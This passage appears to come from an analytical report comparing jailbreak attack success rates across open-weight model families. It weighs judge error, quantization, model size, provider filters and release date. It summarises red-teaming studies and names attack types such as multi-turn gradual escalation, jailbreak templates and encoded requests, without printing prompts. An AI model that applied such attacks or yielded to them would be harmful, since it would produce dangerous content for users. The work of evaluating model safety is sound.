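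The effect of compression has been measured better. People who run models on laptops usually use 4-bit copies, in which each parameter is rounded to one of 16 values. Kaya (2026), in *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*, sent 400 jailbreak prompts to the original and 4-bit versions of several small models. The original Llama 3.2 3B complied with 45.0% of them and the 4-bit copy with 34.8%. The copy also refused more of the harmless requests that resembled jailbreaks, so it was not better at recognising harm. Qwen2.5-3B's rate fell by only about two points, so compressing both models would have changed the gap between them by about eight points. Under a different type of attack, compression raised Qwen's rate from 18.0% to 24.2% and left Llama's unchanged.

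The direction of the change is hard to predict. Another common 4-bit format barely changed either model's behaviour. Kaya concludes that testers have to compare each compressed copy with its original.

Kaya also cut off replies after 128 tokens, and this seems to have affected the scores. Under the second type of attack, the judge labelled an estimated 21% of Qwen's replies harmful, but Kaya, labelling them by hand, put the figure at 38%. Many replies had ended just as the model was starting to comply, and the judge tended not to count those as harmful.

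The hosting provider matters too. *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) points out that companies hosting the same open-weight model may add different safety filters and compress it differently, though the paper measures things like speed and price instead of safety. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes a filter on DeepSeek's official service and reports safety comparisons with and without it, but the competitors' scores include whatever filters those companies use.

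The only measured case of a provider blocking prompts before they reach the model is small. In Ubicloud's *AI Safety Study for DeepSeek V4, Kimi K2.6, and Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), which a cloud company commissioned, Kimi's provider blocked three prompts. The testers left these out of Kimi's score because the model had not refused them.

Attack success rates can also depend on which text the judge reads. In the same study, DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 93.5 out of 100 on standard jailbreak tests, which assess only the visible answer. When the testers used an adaptive attacker and also counted harmful content in the model's reasoning text, 9 of 12 attack ideas worked on DeepSeek, compared with one of 12 on Claude Opus 4.8. The testers changed the attacker and the scoring together, so it is unclear how much each contributed to DeepSeek's worse result.

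### Cisco's comparison of the five families

Chang and colleagues meet some of these conditions in their November 2025 study. They used the same goals, attack strategies and judge for every model. For the single-message test, they chose 1,024 prompts per model "using a consistent strategy", but they don't state that every model got the same prompts. The prompt collection is private, so outsiders can't check whether all the prompts were harmful. They counted a response as a failure if it broke the model's "intended safety guardrails or policies", and it is unclear how this applied to Mistral Large 2, which came without moderation.

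The adaptive attacker had a different conversation with each model, but the test can still estimate how often the same attacker succeeds against each one.

It does make the single-message and conversation results hard to compare with each other, because a conversation of five to ten turns gives the attacker several chances. If each of ten turns had an independent 12.7% chance of success, which was Qwen's ASR on single messages, the attacker would succeed in

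1 − 0.873^10 ≈ 74%

of conversations. Qwen's actual figure was 86%, so a large part of the increase might come from extra attempts. The same sum predicts 81% for Gemma, whose actual figure was 26%, so the number of attempts can't be the whole story.

Cisco published no confidence intervals, which would show how much the results might vary by chance. For single messages, intervals estimated from the sample size are about two points either way for most of the models. There may have been 480 conversations per model, but they covered only 96 goals, and five conversations about the same goal are not independent tests. Treating the sample size as 96, which is cautious, gives a margin of about 11 points on the difference between Qwen and DeepSeek, larger than the measured 6.5 points. Mistral and Llama are also too close to separate on this basis, but Gemma is still far ahead of the other four.

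Small samples have misled other testers. *Policy-Grounded Safety Evaluation of 20 Large Language Models* (2025) describes a 34-point gap between the best and worst models that was not statistically significant, because each model had only ten evaluations. Latif and colleagues ran the same models twice with matching settings, and one version was 3 points less safe than the original model in the first run but 5.5 points safer in the second. Chang and colleagues recommend using at least 4,096 prompts and repeating them three to five times.

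The judge, GPT-3.5 Turbo, is a more serious weakness because Chang and colleagues don't report checking its decisions against human labels for any model. They also don't list the system prompts or the compression used, or say which models they ran themselves and which they accessed through a hosting service that might have applied filters.

Cisco tested the models with its own product and recommends the kind of protection it sells, so it has a reason to stress that every model is vulnerable. It has a less obvious reason to want Gemma to score better than Mistral, so the conflict of interest casts more doubt on the study's tone than on its ranking.

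### Gaps that are large enough

Attack success rates from different studies don't belong in one ranking. DeepSeek R1's 100% in Cisco's earlier test is the share of goals on which an automated program eventually succeeded, while V3.1's 18% is the share of single messages that worked. Comparing the two directly would wrongly suggest that DeepSeek had made its models five times safer in a few months. The US government's comparisons are also unsound, at least as evidence about training, because they set Chinese models without filters against American services with them.

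Within Cisco's study, the gap between Gemma-3-1B and the other four families in conversations is probably real. DeepSeek came closest, with an attack success rate 54 points higher than Gemma's. Judge error alone could explain that gap only if the judge, GPT-3.5 Turbo, was wrong about more than a quarter of the conversations on average across the two models, in directions that favoured Gemma. *MultiBreak* shows that a judge can be that inaccurate, but this isn't the most likely explanation. Even if the gap is real, it may exist because Gemma-3-1B is too small to follow the attacks. The order of the other four is not reliable, because judge errors of 7% on each model could produce the whole 13-point range between them.

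DiagSafe, the Tencent benchmark, meets the conditions better because its testers ran bare models and checked the judge against human judgments. If the judge was wrong about 5% of the time on every model, as it was in that check, its errors could create a false gap of at most 10 percentage points. Llama 3.3 70B's unsafe rate on child sexual content was 24 points higher than Qwen3.6-27B's, so Qwen very likely did better in that category.

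The evidence for Mistral 7B's poor record on plain requests is also fairly strong. *SORRY-Bench* and Niloy and Rahaman's test both put it more than 40 points behind a Gemma model. Niloy and Rahaman's judge may have exaggerated the harm, but two sets of testers would have had to make large errors in the same direction to produce both results.

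## Whether model size explains the differences

The models in Cisco's comparison ranged from 1 billion to 671 billion parameters, so some apparent differences between developers could be due to size. Most studies find that size alone is a poor predictor of how easy a model is to jailbreak. In Cisco's conversations, however, the attack success rate (ASR) rose almost in step with one measure of size. Among models of similar size, Mistral's older ones still do far worse than the rest, but the gaps between Llama, Qwen and Gemma are often small.

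### Size within a family

The best-known evidence against a size effect comes from Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *HarmBench*, the source of the requests that Cisco used against DeepSeek R1. They ran 18 attack methods on 33 models and defences. They tried to keep a model's ability from affecting its score by counting a response as harmful if the model clearly attempted the task, even if its code didn't work.

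They found no correlation between size and robustness across six families with models of 7 to 70 billion parameters. The table shows some of their results on 200 harmful requests. The second column covers jailbreaks people had written and shared online, and the third covers an attack in which another model keeps rewriting the prompt.

| Model | ASR, direct requests | ASR, shared jailbreaks | ASR, rewriting attacker |
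| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 2 7B | 0.0% | 0.1% | 7.5% |
| Llama 2 13B | 0.5% | 0.6% | 15.0% |
| Llama 2 70B | 0.0% | 0.0% | 7.5% |
| Qwen 7B | 7.0% | 28.4% | 58.0% |
| Qwen 14B | 9.5% | 31.5% | 51.5% |
| Qwen 72B | 8.5% | 42.2% | 54.5% |
| Mistral 7B | 46.0% | 71.1% | 61.0% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 40.0% | 60.9% | 68.8% |

Llama 2 70B has ten times as many parameters as Llama 2 7B, but their results are almost identical. Qwen's attack success rate on shared jailbreaks did rise by 14 percentage points from the smallest model to the largest, but the gaps between the three 7-billion-parameter models are much larger. Mazeika and colleagues conclude that training data and methods matter far more than size. They note that Meta put Llama 2 through several rounds of attacks by human testers during training, while Mistral used no specific safety measures.

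This is fairly strong evidence for effort, but only for models from 2023. The test included no Gemma or DeepSeek models and nothing smaller than 7 billion parameters. Larger models did worse on one kind of request. When asked directly for copyrighted text, Qwen 7B reproduced it 4% of the time and Qwen 72B 26%, probably because the smaller model hadn't memorized the text.

### Why safety training may work better on large models

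*Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (Howe, McKenzie and colleagues, 2025) examwined how model size affects resistance to attacks, with and without safety training. Most of the models tested were classifiers, which do simple jobs such as deciding whether an email is spam. An attack succeeded if adding machine-generated text to the input changed the model's answer from correct to wrong.

Among models without safety training, larger ones were sometimes more robust and sometimes not. On film reviews, attacks succeeded almost every time against a model with 7.6 million parameters and less than 20% of the time against one with about 12 billion. On spam, attacks succeeded more often against a 6.7-billion-parameter model than against one about fifty times smaller.

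The team then trained the models on successful attacks, attacked them again, and repeated the process. On several tasks, five rounds cut the attack success rate from above 90% to below 20%. Larger models needed fewer examples to reach a given level of robustness, but more computing power overall, because they use more of it to process each example.

Howe and colleagues also tested Alibaba's instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 models, from 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, on harmful questions. Robustness to the attack rose steadily with size. The score counted only questions that the model had refused before the attack, so differences in content policy can't explain the trend. They think the larger models benefited more from the safety training that Alibaba gave all of them.

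If that is right, a developer that uses the same safety examples for a small model and a large one should find that the large one is safer. Llama 3.3 70B and Mistral Large 2 were among the largest models in Cisco's test and had the two highest attack success rates in conversations, so this effect would make their results reflect worse on Meta and Mistral. The argument is tentative because most of the evidence comes from classifiers and none comes from long conversations.

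In Giskard's Phare benchmark, size had little to do with jailbreak resistance overall, but Berenstein found that larger models were better at withholding dangerous instructions and unauthorised medical advice. Less capable models were better at resisting jailbreaks that hide a request in a code, apparently because they couldn't decode it.

### Cisco's eight models in order of size

A mixture-of-experts model uses far fewer parameters for each token than it has in total. The number it uses, called its active parameters, is a rough guide to how much computation goes into an answer. This table lists the models that Chang and colleagues tested in order of active parameters.

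| Model | Total parameters | Active parameters | Multi-turn ASR |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma-3-1B | 1 billion | 1 billion | 25.86% |
| GPT-OSS-20b | 21 billion | 3.6 billion | 39.66% |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 106 billion | 12 billion | 48.36% |
| Phi-4 | 14 billion | 14 billion | 54.20% |
| Qwen3-32B | 32 billion | 32 billion | 86.18% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 671 billion | 37 billion | 79.65% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 70 billion | 70 billion | 87.02% |
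| Mistral Large 2 | 123 billion | 123 billion | 92.78% |

Only Qwen and DeepSeek are out of order. Spearman's correlation measures how well two rankings agree, from −1 for opposite orders to 1 for the same order. It depends on d, the difference between a model's two ranks:

ρ = 1 − 6 × (sum of d²) / (n × (n² − 1)).

Qwen and DeepSeek are each one place off, so the sum of d² is 2. With eight models,

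ρ = 1 − (6 × 2) / (8 × 63) ≈ 0.98.

If one ranks the models by total parameters instead, GLM-4.5-Air and DeepSeek move well up the order, the sum of d² rises to 32, and

ρ = 1 − (6 × 32) / (8 × 63) ≈ 0.62.

Cisco didn't publish either correlation. Both come from combining its results with the models' parameter counts. The 0.98 is somewhat suspect because active parameters were chosen as the measure of size after the results were known, and keeping the better of two measures overstates the link. The 0.62 is below the usual threshold for statistical significance with eight models, about 0.74.

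The order of the last four models is unreliable because Cisco's judge may have made errors. The split between two groups is more reliable. The four models with up to 14 billion active parameters had ASRs of 26% to 54%, and the four with at least 32 billion had ASRs of 80% to 93%. If size were unrelated to ASR, the four largest models would have the four highest ASRs about one time in 70.

That still doesn't show that size was the cause. The four models in the worse group come from Alibaba, DeepSeek, Meta and Mistral, the same four developers that, according to Chang and colleagues, either didn't discuss safety in their technical reports or left much of it to deployers. Splitting the eight models by size therefore gives the same groups as splitting them by what their developers wrote about safety. With one model per developer, no calculation on these results can separate the two explanations.

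Single-message attacks are slightly more informative. Failure rates on them have a correlation of about 0.69 with active parameters, and Gemma is the main exception. It failed more often than GPT-OSS, GLM-4.5-Air, Phi-4 and Qwen, all of which are larger. So Gemma wasn't especially good at refusing, and it had an advantage only when the attack required it to follow a long conversation.

### Models too weak to jailbreak

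A jailbreak works only if the model understands it. One can write the chance of a harmful response as

P(harmful response) = P(model follows the attack) × P(it complies, given that it follows).

Safety training lowers the second factor, but a very weak model can score well because the first is low. If Gemma-3-1B complied as often as Qwen3-32B whenever it followed the attack, it would match Cisco's result by following only

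25.86% / 86.18% ≈ 30%

of the conversations.

There is good evidence that some small models get their scores this way. Wang, He and colleagues (2025), in *Can Small Language Models Reliably Resist Jailbreak Attacks?*, tested 59 models of up to 5 billion parameters on 70 harmful questions, asked both plainly and with 11 kinds of attack. Two very small models called MobiLlama, which Meta did not make, gave harmful answers to 53% and 64% of the plain questions, so they obviously had little safety training. Yet a multi-turn attack that escalates gradually succeeded against them only 1% and 9% of the time. The team also scored how relevant each response was to the attacker's goal, and found that the model families that looked tougher against complex attacks than against plain questions tended to give off-topic responses.

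Size had almost no correlation with average attack success rate across the 59 models (ρ = 0.11). But larger models tended to do worse against two attacks that adapt elaborate jailbreak templates (ρ = 0.44 and 0.50). This was clearest among Google's models, where both attacks failed every time against a Gemma 3 model with 270 million parameters but succeeded 87% and 93% of the time against Gemma-3-1B, the model that did best in Cisco's conversations.

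Gemma-3-1B can therefore follow some complicated attacks, and it isn't safe against them. It may still lose track in a conversation of five to ten turns, but the multi-turn results from Wang and colleagues give little support for this. Under gradual escalation, Gemma-3-1B had an ASR of 44% and Qwen3-14B, a larger model included for comparison, had 46%, a difference of one question out of 70. But Cisco, which also used gradual escalation, found 24% for Gemma-3-1B and 89% for Qwen3-32B.

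The two teams used different questions, attackers and judges, and Qwen3-14B is less than half the size of Qwen3-32B, so the results don't strictly contradict each other. But if Gemma-3-1B were unusually safe in conversations, whether because of its size or Google's work, both tests should show some sign of it. Much of the gap Cisco found may come from how it ran the test.

### Tests in which larger models are safer

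Several studies find the opposite of Cisco's pattern. *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming* (Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues, 2025) tested language models against each other in more than 600 attacker-target pairings and measured their capability with MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult exam questions. More capable models were better attackers and harder targets, and attacks succeeded much less often once the target was more capable than the attacker.

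By that rule, GPT-3.5 Turbo should have had little success against Llama 3.3 70B and Mistral Large 2, two much more capable models, but in Cisco's test it jailbroke them about nine times out of ten. One possible reason for the different results is that Panfilov and colleagues gave every target the same safety system prompt, which may have reduced the differences between developers. Cisco doesn't report using one.

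The three Llama 2 models and Llama 3 8B were much harder to jailbreak than their ability predicted. The team credits heavy safety tuning and found that later Llama models had lost this advantage. Size can't explain the early models' resistance, because they range from 7 to 70 billion parameters. This is some of the best evidence that a developer's training choices matter, and that Meta's choices changed. The team wanted to measure each model's defences by the computing power spent on its safety training, but developers don't publish that figure.

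Pal (2026), in *Jailbreaks Are Global or Regional?*, also found that larger models were safer. Pal sent 400 harmful requests to each of 12 models, first plainly and then inside published jailbreak templates. These are the results for two families:

| Model | ASR, plain requests | ASR, with templates |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 11.8% | 70.8% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 8.8% | 51.2% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 1.8% | 12.6% |
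| Llama 3.2 1B | 16.0% | 65.6% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 10.6% | 53.8% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 3.4% | 17.4% |

Measured in percentage points, the templates seem to hurt the small models much more. For example, they widen the gap in harmful response rates between Qwen2.5 7B and 72B from 7 points to 39. Part of this increase comes from using percentage points, because a rate that starts near zero has to multiply many times before it rises by many points. Pal therefore compared the odds of a harmful response, p / (1 − p), which the templates multiplied by similar factors, about 11 for the 7B model and 8 for the 72B model. The larger Qwen was already safer on plain requests, and the templates mostly magnified that advantage.

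If a tester compares a small model from one developer with a large model from another, the difference between them can be modest on plain requests but very large on a jailbreak test.

However, Pal's size effect may not be entirely real. Pal ran the small models as compressed 4-bit copies and the large ones through hosted services, which may add filters. The randomness settings also varied between models. The judge agreed less with a human checker on the models with the highest ASRs, though the difference between small and large models remained when Pal stopped counting confused replies as harmful.

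### Attacks that favour small models

Papers that introduce new attacks tend to report that larger models are easier to jailbreak. *Turning Logic Against Itself* (2025) found this for Llama, Gemma 2 and Phi-3, with average increases of about 8 to 12 points, depending on the test set. *RED QUEEN* (2024) found it in a multi-turn test, where smaller models often had trouble following the scenario. *Dialogue Injection Attack* (2025) found it in every family tested except Llama 3. Researchers who introduce an attack have some reason to highlight results against large models, but three papers are unlikely to have found the same trend by chance.

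In Cisco's May 2026 test of closed models, the larger model was also easier to attack. Attacks in conversation succeeded twice as often against GPT-5.4 as against its two smaller versions. *JailBound* (2026) found that attack success neither rose nor fell steadily with size. In the Qwen2.5, Qwen3.5 and Gemma series, its attacks worked best on medium-sized models, with 14, 9 and 12 billion parameters respectively.

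These results are less contradictory than they look. A larger model seems to recognise plain harmful requests and familiar attack templates more reliably, if its developer has trained it to refuse them. It is also better at following elaborate scenarios and decoding disguised requests, which makes some attacks more likely to succeed. Which effect is stronger depends on the attack, so no single formula can correct a developer's score for model size.

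### How much of the variation belongs to the provider

Failure First, a research programme on the safety of AI in robots, tried to measure the influence of provider and model size directly, using jailbreak results for 21 models from 12 providers. In its analysis, the provider explained 65.3% of the variation in attack success rate and parameter count explained 1.1%. It concluded that the provider is 57.5 times as predictive as size, and described Nvidia as having "under-invested" in safety.

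The 65.3% is much less impressive than it sounds. The analysis gives each provider its own average and counts how much of the variation those averages capture. A provider with only one model fits perfectly, because the average is that model's score. At least three of the 12 must have had only one, since 12 providers with two models each would need 24 models. Even if the provider made no difference at all, one would expect the averages to capture

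(12 − 1) / (21 − 1) = 55%

of the variation by chance.

The standard test for this compares the variation between providers with the variation among models from the same provider, after allowing for the number of averages:

F = (0.653 / 11) / (0.347 / 9) ≈ 1.54.

Chance alone would produce a value at least that high roughly a quarter of the time, so the result isn't statistically significant. The adjusted share, which corrects for the number of providers, is

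1 − (0.347 / 9) / (1 / 20) ≈ 23%.

The same correction reduces size's share to about zero. The provider may well matter more than size, but this analysis doesn't show that it matters 57 times as much.

The size figures are also doubtful. Anthropic and OpenAI don't publish parameter counts for their closed models, but Failure First included such models in its size analysis, so some of its numbers must be guesses. Wrong sizes would tend to hide a real relationship between size and safety. Failure First also acknowledges that it tested different providers' models on partly different prompts, and that 21 models are too few to detect a small effect of size.

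Among models from the same provider, ASR fell with size for OpenAI, stayed about the same for Nvidia and rose for Mistral, from 0% for a 7-billion-parameter model to 29.5% for one with 123 billion. Failure First suggests that the smaller Mistral model was too weak to understand the attacks. That seems unlikely, because shared jailbreaks succeeded against Mistral 7B 71% of the time in tests by Mazeika and colleagues. The 0% result may instead be due to the choice of prompts, a small sample or a fault in the setup.

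### Comparing models of the same size

A simpler way to control for size is to compare models with about the same number of parameters. Several tests allow this for at least two of the five families. Each figure below is an ASR, with the model's size in brackets.

| Test | Llama | Qwen | Gemma | Mistral |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mazeika and colleagues, shared jailbreaks | 0.1% (7B) | 28.4% (7B) | not tested | 71.1% (7B) |
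| Niloy and Rahaman, all prompts | 18.4% (8B) | 29.2% (7B) | 26.0% (9B) | 62.0% (7B) |
| Wang and colleagues, average of all tests | 39.3% (3B) | 40.5% (4B) | 38.4% (2B) | not tested |
| Pal, templates, small models | 65.6% (1B) | 70.8% (0.5B) | 65.2% (2B) | not tested |
| Pal, templates, large models | 17.4% (70B) | 12.6% (72B) | not tested | not tested |

Mistral 7B did far worse than models of similar size in both tests that included it, so size can't explain its poor record. The same may be true of Mistral Large 2, but the evidence is weaker because nobody has compared it with several models of its own size. In Cisco's conversations, the model closest to it in active parameters was Llama 3.3 70B, which did only six points better.

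Llama, Qwen and Gemma are much closer together, with no two more than six points apart in the last three rows of the table. Niloy and Rahaman found somewhat larger gaps, and Llama 2 was far ahead of the first Qwen models in 2023. No row has a gap like the 60 points between Gemma and Qwen in Cisco's conversations. DeepSeek is hard to include in such a table because its main models are much larger than most others and its small ones are retrained versions of other companies' models.

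Niloy and Rahaman also checked whether size predicted ASR among their seven models, which had 3 to 14 billion parameters. Larger models tended to be safer, but the correlation (−0.64) wasn't statistically significant (p = 0.12). In Cisco's test, the correlation between ASR and total parameters was about as strong but in the opposite direction (0.62). With so few models, a correlation of that size can easily appear by chance in either direction.

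Comparisons within a family hold the developer constant, though not always the training. Jaiswal and colleagues tested a smaller and a larger version of Gemma 3, Qwen3, Llama 3.2 and DeepSeek-R1. Between 31% and 71% of the prompt injections succeeded against the smaller versions, and none succeeded against the larger ones, which had 3 to 7 billion parameters. Some of those zeros may reflect faults, since Qwen3 4B later failed to complete a single run of the jailbreak test. But the larger Llama and DeepSeek models mostly gave clear refusals. On jailbreaks, the larger Llama model did much worse than the smaller one.

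Google's choices can't have differed much between two Gemma 3 models released together, yet the 1-billion-parameter model had an injection ASR of 63% and the 4-billion-parameter model had 0%. A ranking of developers based on one model each therefore partly reflects which models the testers picked. Cisco could check how much this affects its own ranking by repeating its conversations with the 4-, 12- and 27-billion-parameter versions of Gemma 3. If their ASRs rose towards Qwen's, most of Google's lead would be due to the size of the model Cisco picked. If they stayed near 26%, the case that Google trained its models better for conversations would be much stronger.

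## Whether release date explains the differences

Mistral Large 2, the oldest model in Cisco's comparison, came out 13 months before the newest, DeepSeek V3.1. Safety methods change quickly, so an old model may do badly mainly because of its age. In large surveys, newer models tend to be safer, but progress within the five families is much less regular. Gemma and DeepSeek improved on at least one test, Qwen got worse and then better, and Llama seems to have gotten worse.

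### How a release date can mislead

A developer that releases later can use safety methods others have already published, so the same effort may produce a safer model. It can also train the model on known jailbreaks and benchmark questions, and the model will then do better on tests that reuse them than against new attacks.

Older models have the opposite problem, because testers may use attacks that nobody had invented when the developer trained the model. This probably isn't the main reason for Mistral Large 2's poor result. At least one of Cisco's five conversation strategies, gradual escalation, had been public since April 2024, before any of the eight models came out.

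Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, tested how much exposure to a known benchmark could help. They trained Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral 7B on HarmBench and then attacked both models in 13 ways. The average ASR on HarmBench requests fell from 60% to 32%. Two newer closed models, OpenAI's o1-mini and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, averaged 20%. Exposure alone could therefore close about

(60 − 32) / (60 − 20) = 70%

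of the gap between the older and newer models. The ASR fell almost as much on a fresh set of requests, so the two models had learned more than to refuse particular questions. Xu and colleagues conclude that better safety training, and not exposure, accounts for most of the newer models' advantage. Their own figures make exposure look more important than that, although they show only what it could do, not what it did for o1-mini or Claude.

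The experiment has some problems. Qwen2.5 came out about seven months after HarmBench, so its training data may have included the HarmBench requests. The results table also gives the same 13 figures for the retrained Mistral on HarmBench and the retrained Qwen on the fresh requests, so one of those columns is probably a copying error.

Old attacks can also make a new model look safer than it is because they were developed against other models. Mitra (2026), in *Non-Monotonic Safety Alignment Across Gemma Generations*, used a program to develop attacks separately against four generations of Gemma, then tried each set on the other three. Of the attacks developed against Gemma 4, 12.3% succeeded, but only 1.4% to 2.8% of those developed against earlier generations worked on it. Testing Gemma 4 with only the older attacks would therefore have understated its attack success rate by a factor of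 at least four. This could happen even if Google didn't train Gemma 4 on the old attacks, because attacks developed against newer generations also mostly failed on older ones, which can't have been trained on them.

### Cisco's eight models in order of release

Chang and colleagues don't list release dates, so the dates come from the developers' announcements. In this table, rank 1 is the oldest model or the lowest ASR, and d is the difference between a model's two ranks.

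| Model | Released | Multi-turn ASR | Date rank | ASR rank | d² |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mistral Large 2 | July 2024 | 92.78% | 1 | 8 | 49 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | December 2024 | 87.02% | 2 | 7 | 25 |
| Phi-4 | December 2024 | 54.20% | 3 | 4 | 1 |
| Gemma-3-1B | March 2025 | 25.86% | 4 | 1 | 9 |
| Qwen3-32B | April 2025 | 86.18% | 5 | 6 | 1 |
| GLM-4.5-Air | July 2025 | 48.36% | 6 | 3 | 9 |
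| GPT-OSS-20b | August 2025 | 39.66% | 7 | 2 | 25 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | August 2025 | 79.65% | 8 | 5 | 9 |

The last column adds up to 128, so Spearman's correlation is

ρ = 1 − (6 × 128) / (8 × 63) ≈ −0.52.

Newer models tended to have lower ASRs. But with eight models, chance alone would produce a correlation at least this strong, in either direction, about one time in five.

The trend also depends on the two oldest models. Removing Mistral Large 2 weakens the correlation to −0.29, and removing Llama 3.3 as well makes it slightly positive, at 0.14. They also have the most active parameters of the eight models, so size could equally explain their poor results.

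Models released around the same time often had very different attack success rates (ASRs), and release date can't explain those differences. Microsoft announced Phi-4 six days after Meta released Llama 3.3, but Phi-4's ASR was 33 points lower. OpenAI and DeepSeek released their models in the same month, but their models' ASRs differed by 40 points.

### Surveys of many models

Giskard compared release dates with overall safety scores for more than 50 models in its Phare benchmark and found an R² of 0.27. That corresponds to a correlation of about 0.52, as strong as the one in Cisco's data, but Giskard's larger sample makes it very unlikely to be due to chance. Release date still leaves 73% of the variation in scores unexplained.

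The improvement doesn't extend to everything Phare measures. Giskard found that newer models were no better at resisting misinformation, getting facts right or withstanding jailbreaks that hide a request in a code. It also found no link between bias and release date (R² = 0.00).

Progress also seems to differ between companies. In December 2025 Berenstein reported that Anthropic's models almost never produced harmful content and that OpenAI's were catching up, while other providers' recent releases showed minimal progress. By July 2026 Phare covered 71 models, and Giskard's event notice *Choosing safer LLMs* described the gap between providers as widening. If so, a few companies may account for much of the overall trend, and Llama, Qwen or Mistral models may not have improved at the average rate.

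The best evidence that release date matters more than the developer comes from *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control*. Nakao and Takemoto (2026) gave 72 models 270 harmful instructions for a simulated hospital robot, such as to ignore an emergency alarm. Newer models' responses broke principles of medical ethics less often, both overall (ρ = −0.61) and among open-weight models alone (ρ = −0.46).

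On average, the Llama models broke the rules in 81% of cases, the Gemma models in 64% and the Qwen models in 63%. Nakao and Takemoto then used a statistical model to estimate the effects of size, release date and family together for 45 open-weight models. A release date one standard deviation later was associated with a violation rate 13 points lower, and a one-standard-deviation increase in size with a rate about 10 points lower. After adjustment for size and date, almost no difference between families remained.

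The calculation can't easily separate the effect of a model's age from the effect of being made by Meta, because Meta released all the Llama models in the test during 2024, while the Gemma and Qwen models continued into 2026. The result therefore doesn't firmly show that the developer has little influence. Nakao and Takemoto call it suggestive because it covers only four families. The test also used plain instructions instead of jailbreaks and included no Mistral models.

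### Successive generations in each family

A change in safety within one model family is better evidence about developer effort than a gap between two families, because a developer's content policy and expectations of deployers usually change less between releases than they differ between companies.

Several tests allow such comparisons. Mitra's test covers Gemma, *How Few-shot Demonstrations Affect Prompt-based Defenses Against LLM Jailbreak Attacks* (2026) includes three generations of small Qwen models, and *FlagEval Findings Report* (2025) includes three DeepSeek releases. *ForesightSafety Bench* has the most recent Llama pair. The table shows ASRs under attack. The rows come from different tests, so only the figures within a row are comparable.

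| Family | Models, oldest to newest | ASR, in the same order |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma | Gemma 1 7B, Gemma 2 9B, Gemma 3 12B, Gemma 4 31B | 21.3%, 19.0%, 33.7%, 12.3% |
| Qwen | Qwen 7B, Qwen2.5 7B, Qwen3 8B | 21.0%, 64.6%, 24.4% |
| DeepSeek | V3-0324, R1-0528, V3.1 | 66.7%, 39.6%, 34.4% |
| Llama | Llama 3.3 70B, Llama 4 Maverick | 4.3%, 30.5% |

Gemma 3 was the weakest generation, which weakens the case for treating Cisco's result for Gemma-3-1B as a sign of Google's special care. Mitra ran the program three times on each model, and Gemma 3's best run was worse than the worst run of either Gemma 2 or Gemma 4. Three runs are too few for statistical significance, but Gemma 3 also had the highest ASR when requests were sent without the program's attacks, at 11.3% compared with about 5% for the others.

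Gemma 4 improved unevenly on Gemma 3. Its ASR fell from 83% to 2% for cybercrime, but only from 80% to 53% for misinformation. These figures depend on a small judge model's labels. Mitra had a larger model check 46 responses that the small one had labelled harmful, and it labelled 74% of them harmful too.

Akinode and colleagues chose models for *TukaBench* partly to see whether newer generations were safer. They conclude that newer generations consistently fail less, but the examples they give are OpenAI's GPT and xAI's Grok models. Gemma is the only one of the five families with two generations in the test. It improved in English, but its refusal rate in African languages fell from 75.5% to 68.8%.

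The three Qwen models in the table are almost the same size, so size can't explain why Qwen2.5 was so much easier to jailbreak. Without an attack, all three gave safe responses at least 94% of the time. The recovery with Qwen3 is less certain, because Xu and colleagues found an average attack success rate of 57% for Qwen2.5-7B and 62% for the far larger Qwen3-235B.

Alibaba's later models have done better. Qwen3.5-27B resisted nearly all the jailbreaks in *aiXamine*, and Qwen 3.8-Max is sixth in F5 Labs' current security ranking, the only model from the five families in the top ten. In the same ranking, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 is first and the newer Sonnet 5.5 is ninth, so even a developer with a strong record doesn't improve its score with every release.

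The success rate of jailbreaks against DeepSeek's models roughly halved between March and August 2025, but the rate for plain harmful requests only fell from 30.8% to 28.3%, or about three prompts out of 120. The testers based their jailbreaks on tactics from a public collection, which DeepSeek could have used in training. CAISI found R1-0528 more secure than V3.1, so the last step in the table may not be a real improvement. A jailbreak already published for V3.2 later worked on V4 Pro, which suggests that DeepSeek's progress was narrow.

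The early Llama generations barely differed on the most clearly harmful requests. In *JailbreakRadar* (2024), average attack success rates for physical harm were 3% for Llama 2 and 0% for Llama 3 and 3.1. For adult content, the rates went from 42% to 20% and then to 51% across the same three models, which may reflect changes in policy more than in safety work. In other tests, Llama 3 complied with more unsafe requests than Llama 2, and later Llama models had lost much of Llama 2's resistance to attack. Those tests and Llama 4 Maverick's result make Llama the clearest case of a model family that became less safe.

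**Mistral.** None of these tests includes both Mistral 7B and Mistral Large 4, so the family's progress since 2023 is hard to judge. Mixtral 8x7B came out about three months after Mistral 7B. In HarmBench, it did 10 points better than Mistral 7B on shared jailbreaks and 8 points worse against an attacker that rewrites its prompts.

### What else changes between generations

Even within a family, a new release usually differs from the last in several ways. Gemma grew from 7 to 31 billion parameters over the four generations Mitra tested, and from Gemma 3 onwards the models could process images. Mitra suspects that adding images disrupted Gemma 3's safety training, but can't rule out a change in the training data or method. If Mitra is right, Google could have put more work into Gemma 3's safety than into Gemma 2's and still released a less safe model.

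Reasoning can affect ASR as much as a new model generation does. In the test above, Qwen3-8B's ASR rose from 24.4% to 48.0% with its reasoning mode on, a larger change than the one between Gemma 3 and Gemma 4. Any user can switch this mode on or off. Berenstein found that reasoning models resisted some kinds of jailbreak better, but warned that developers had usually changed their training data and methods at the same time.

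DeepSeek's V3-0324 and V3.1 give the cleanest comparison, because they have the same number of parameters and the table gives V3.1's result without reasoning. The fall from 66.7% to 34.4% is therefore fairly good evidence that DeepSeek changed something in its training that made the model harder to jailbreak. The change could have been a large safety project or a modest set of training examples based on known attacks.

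### Whether age excuses Mistral's older models

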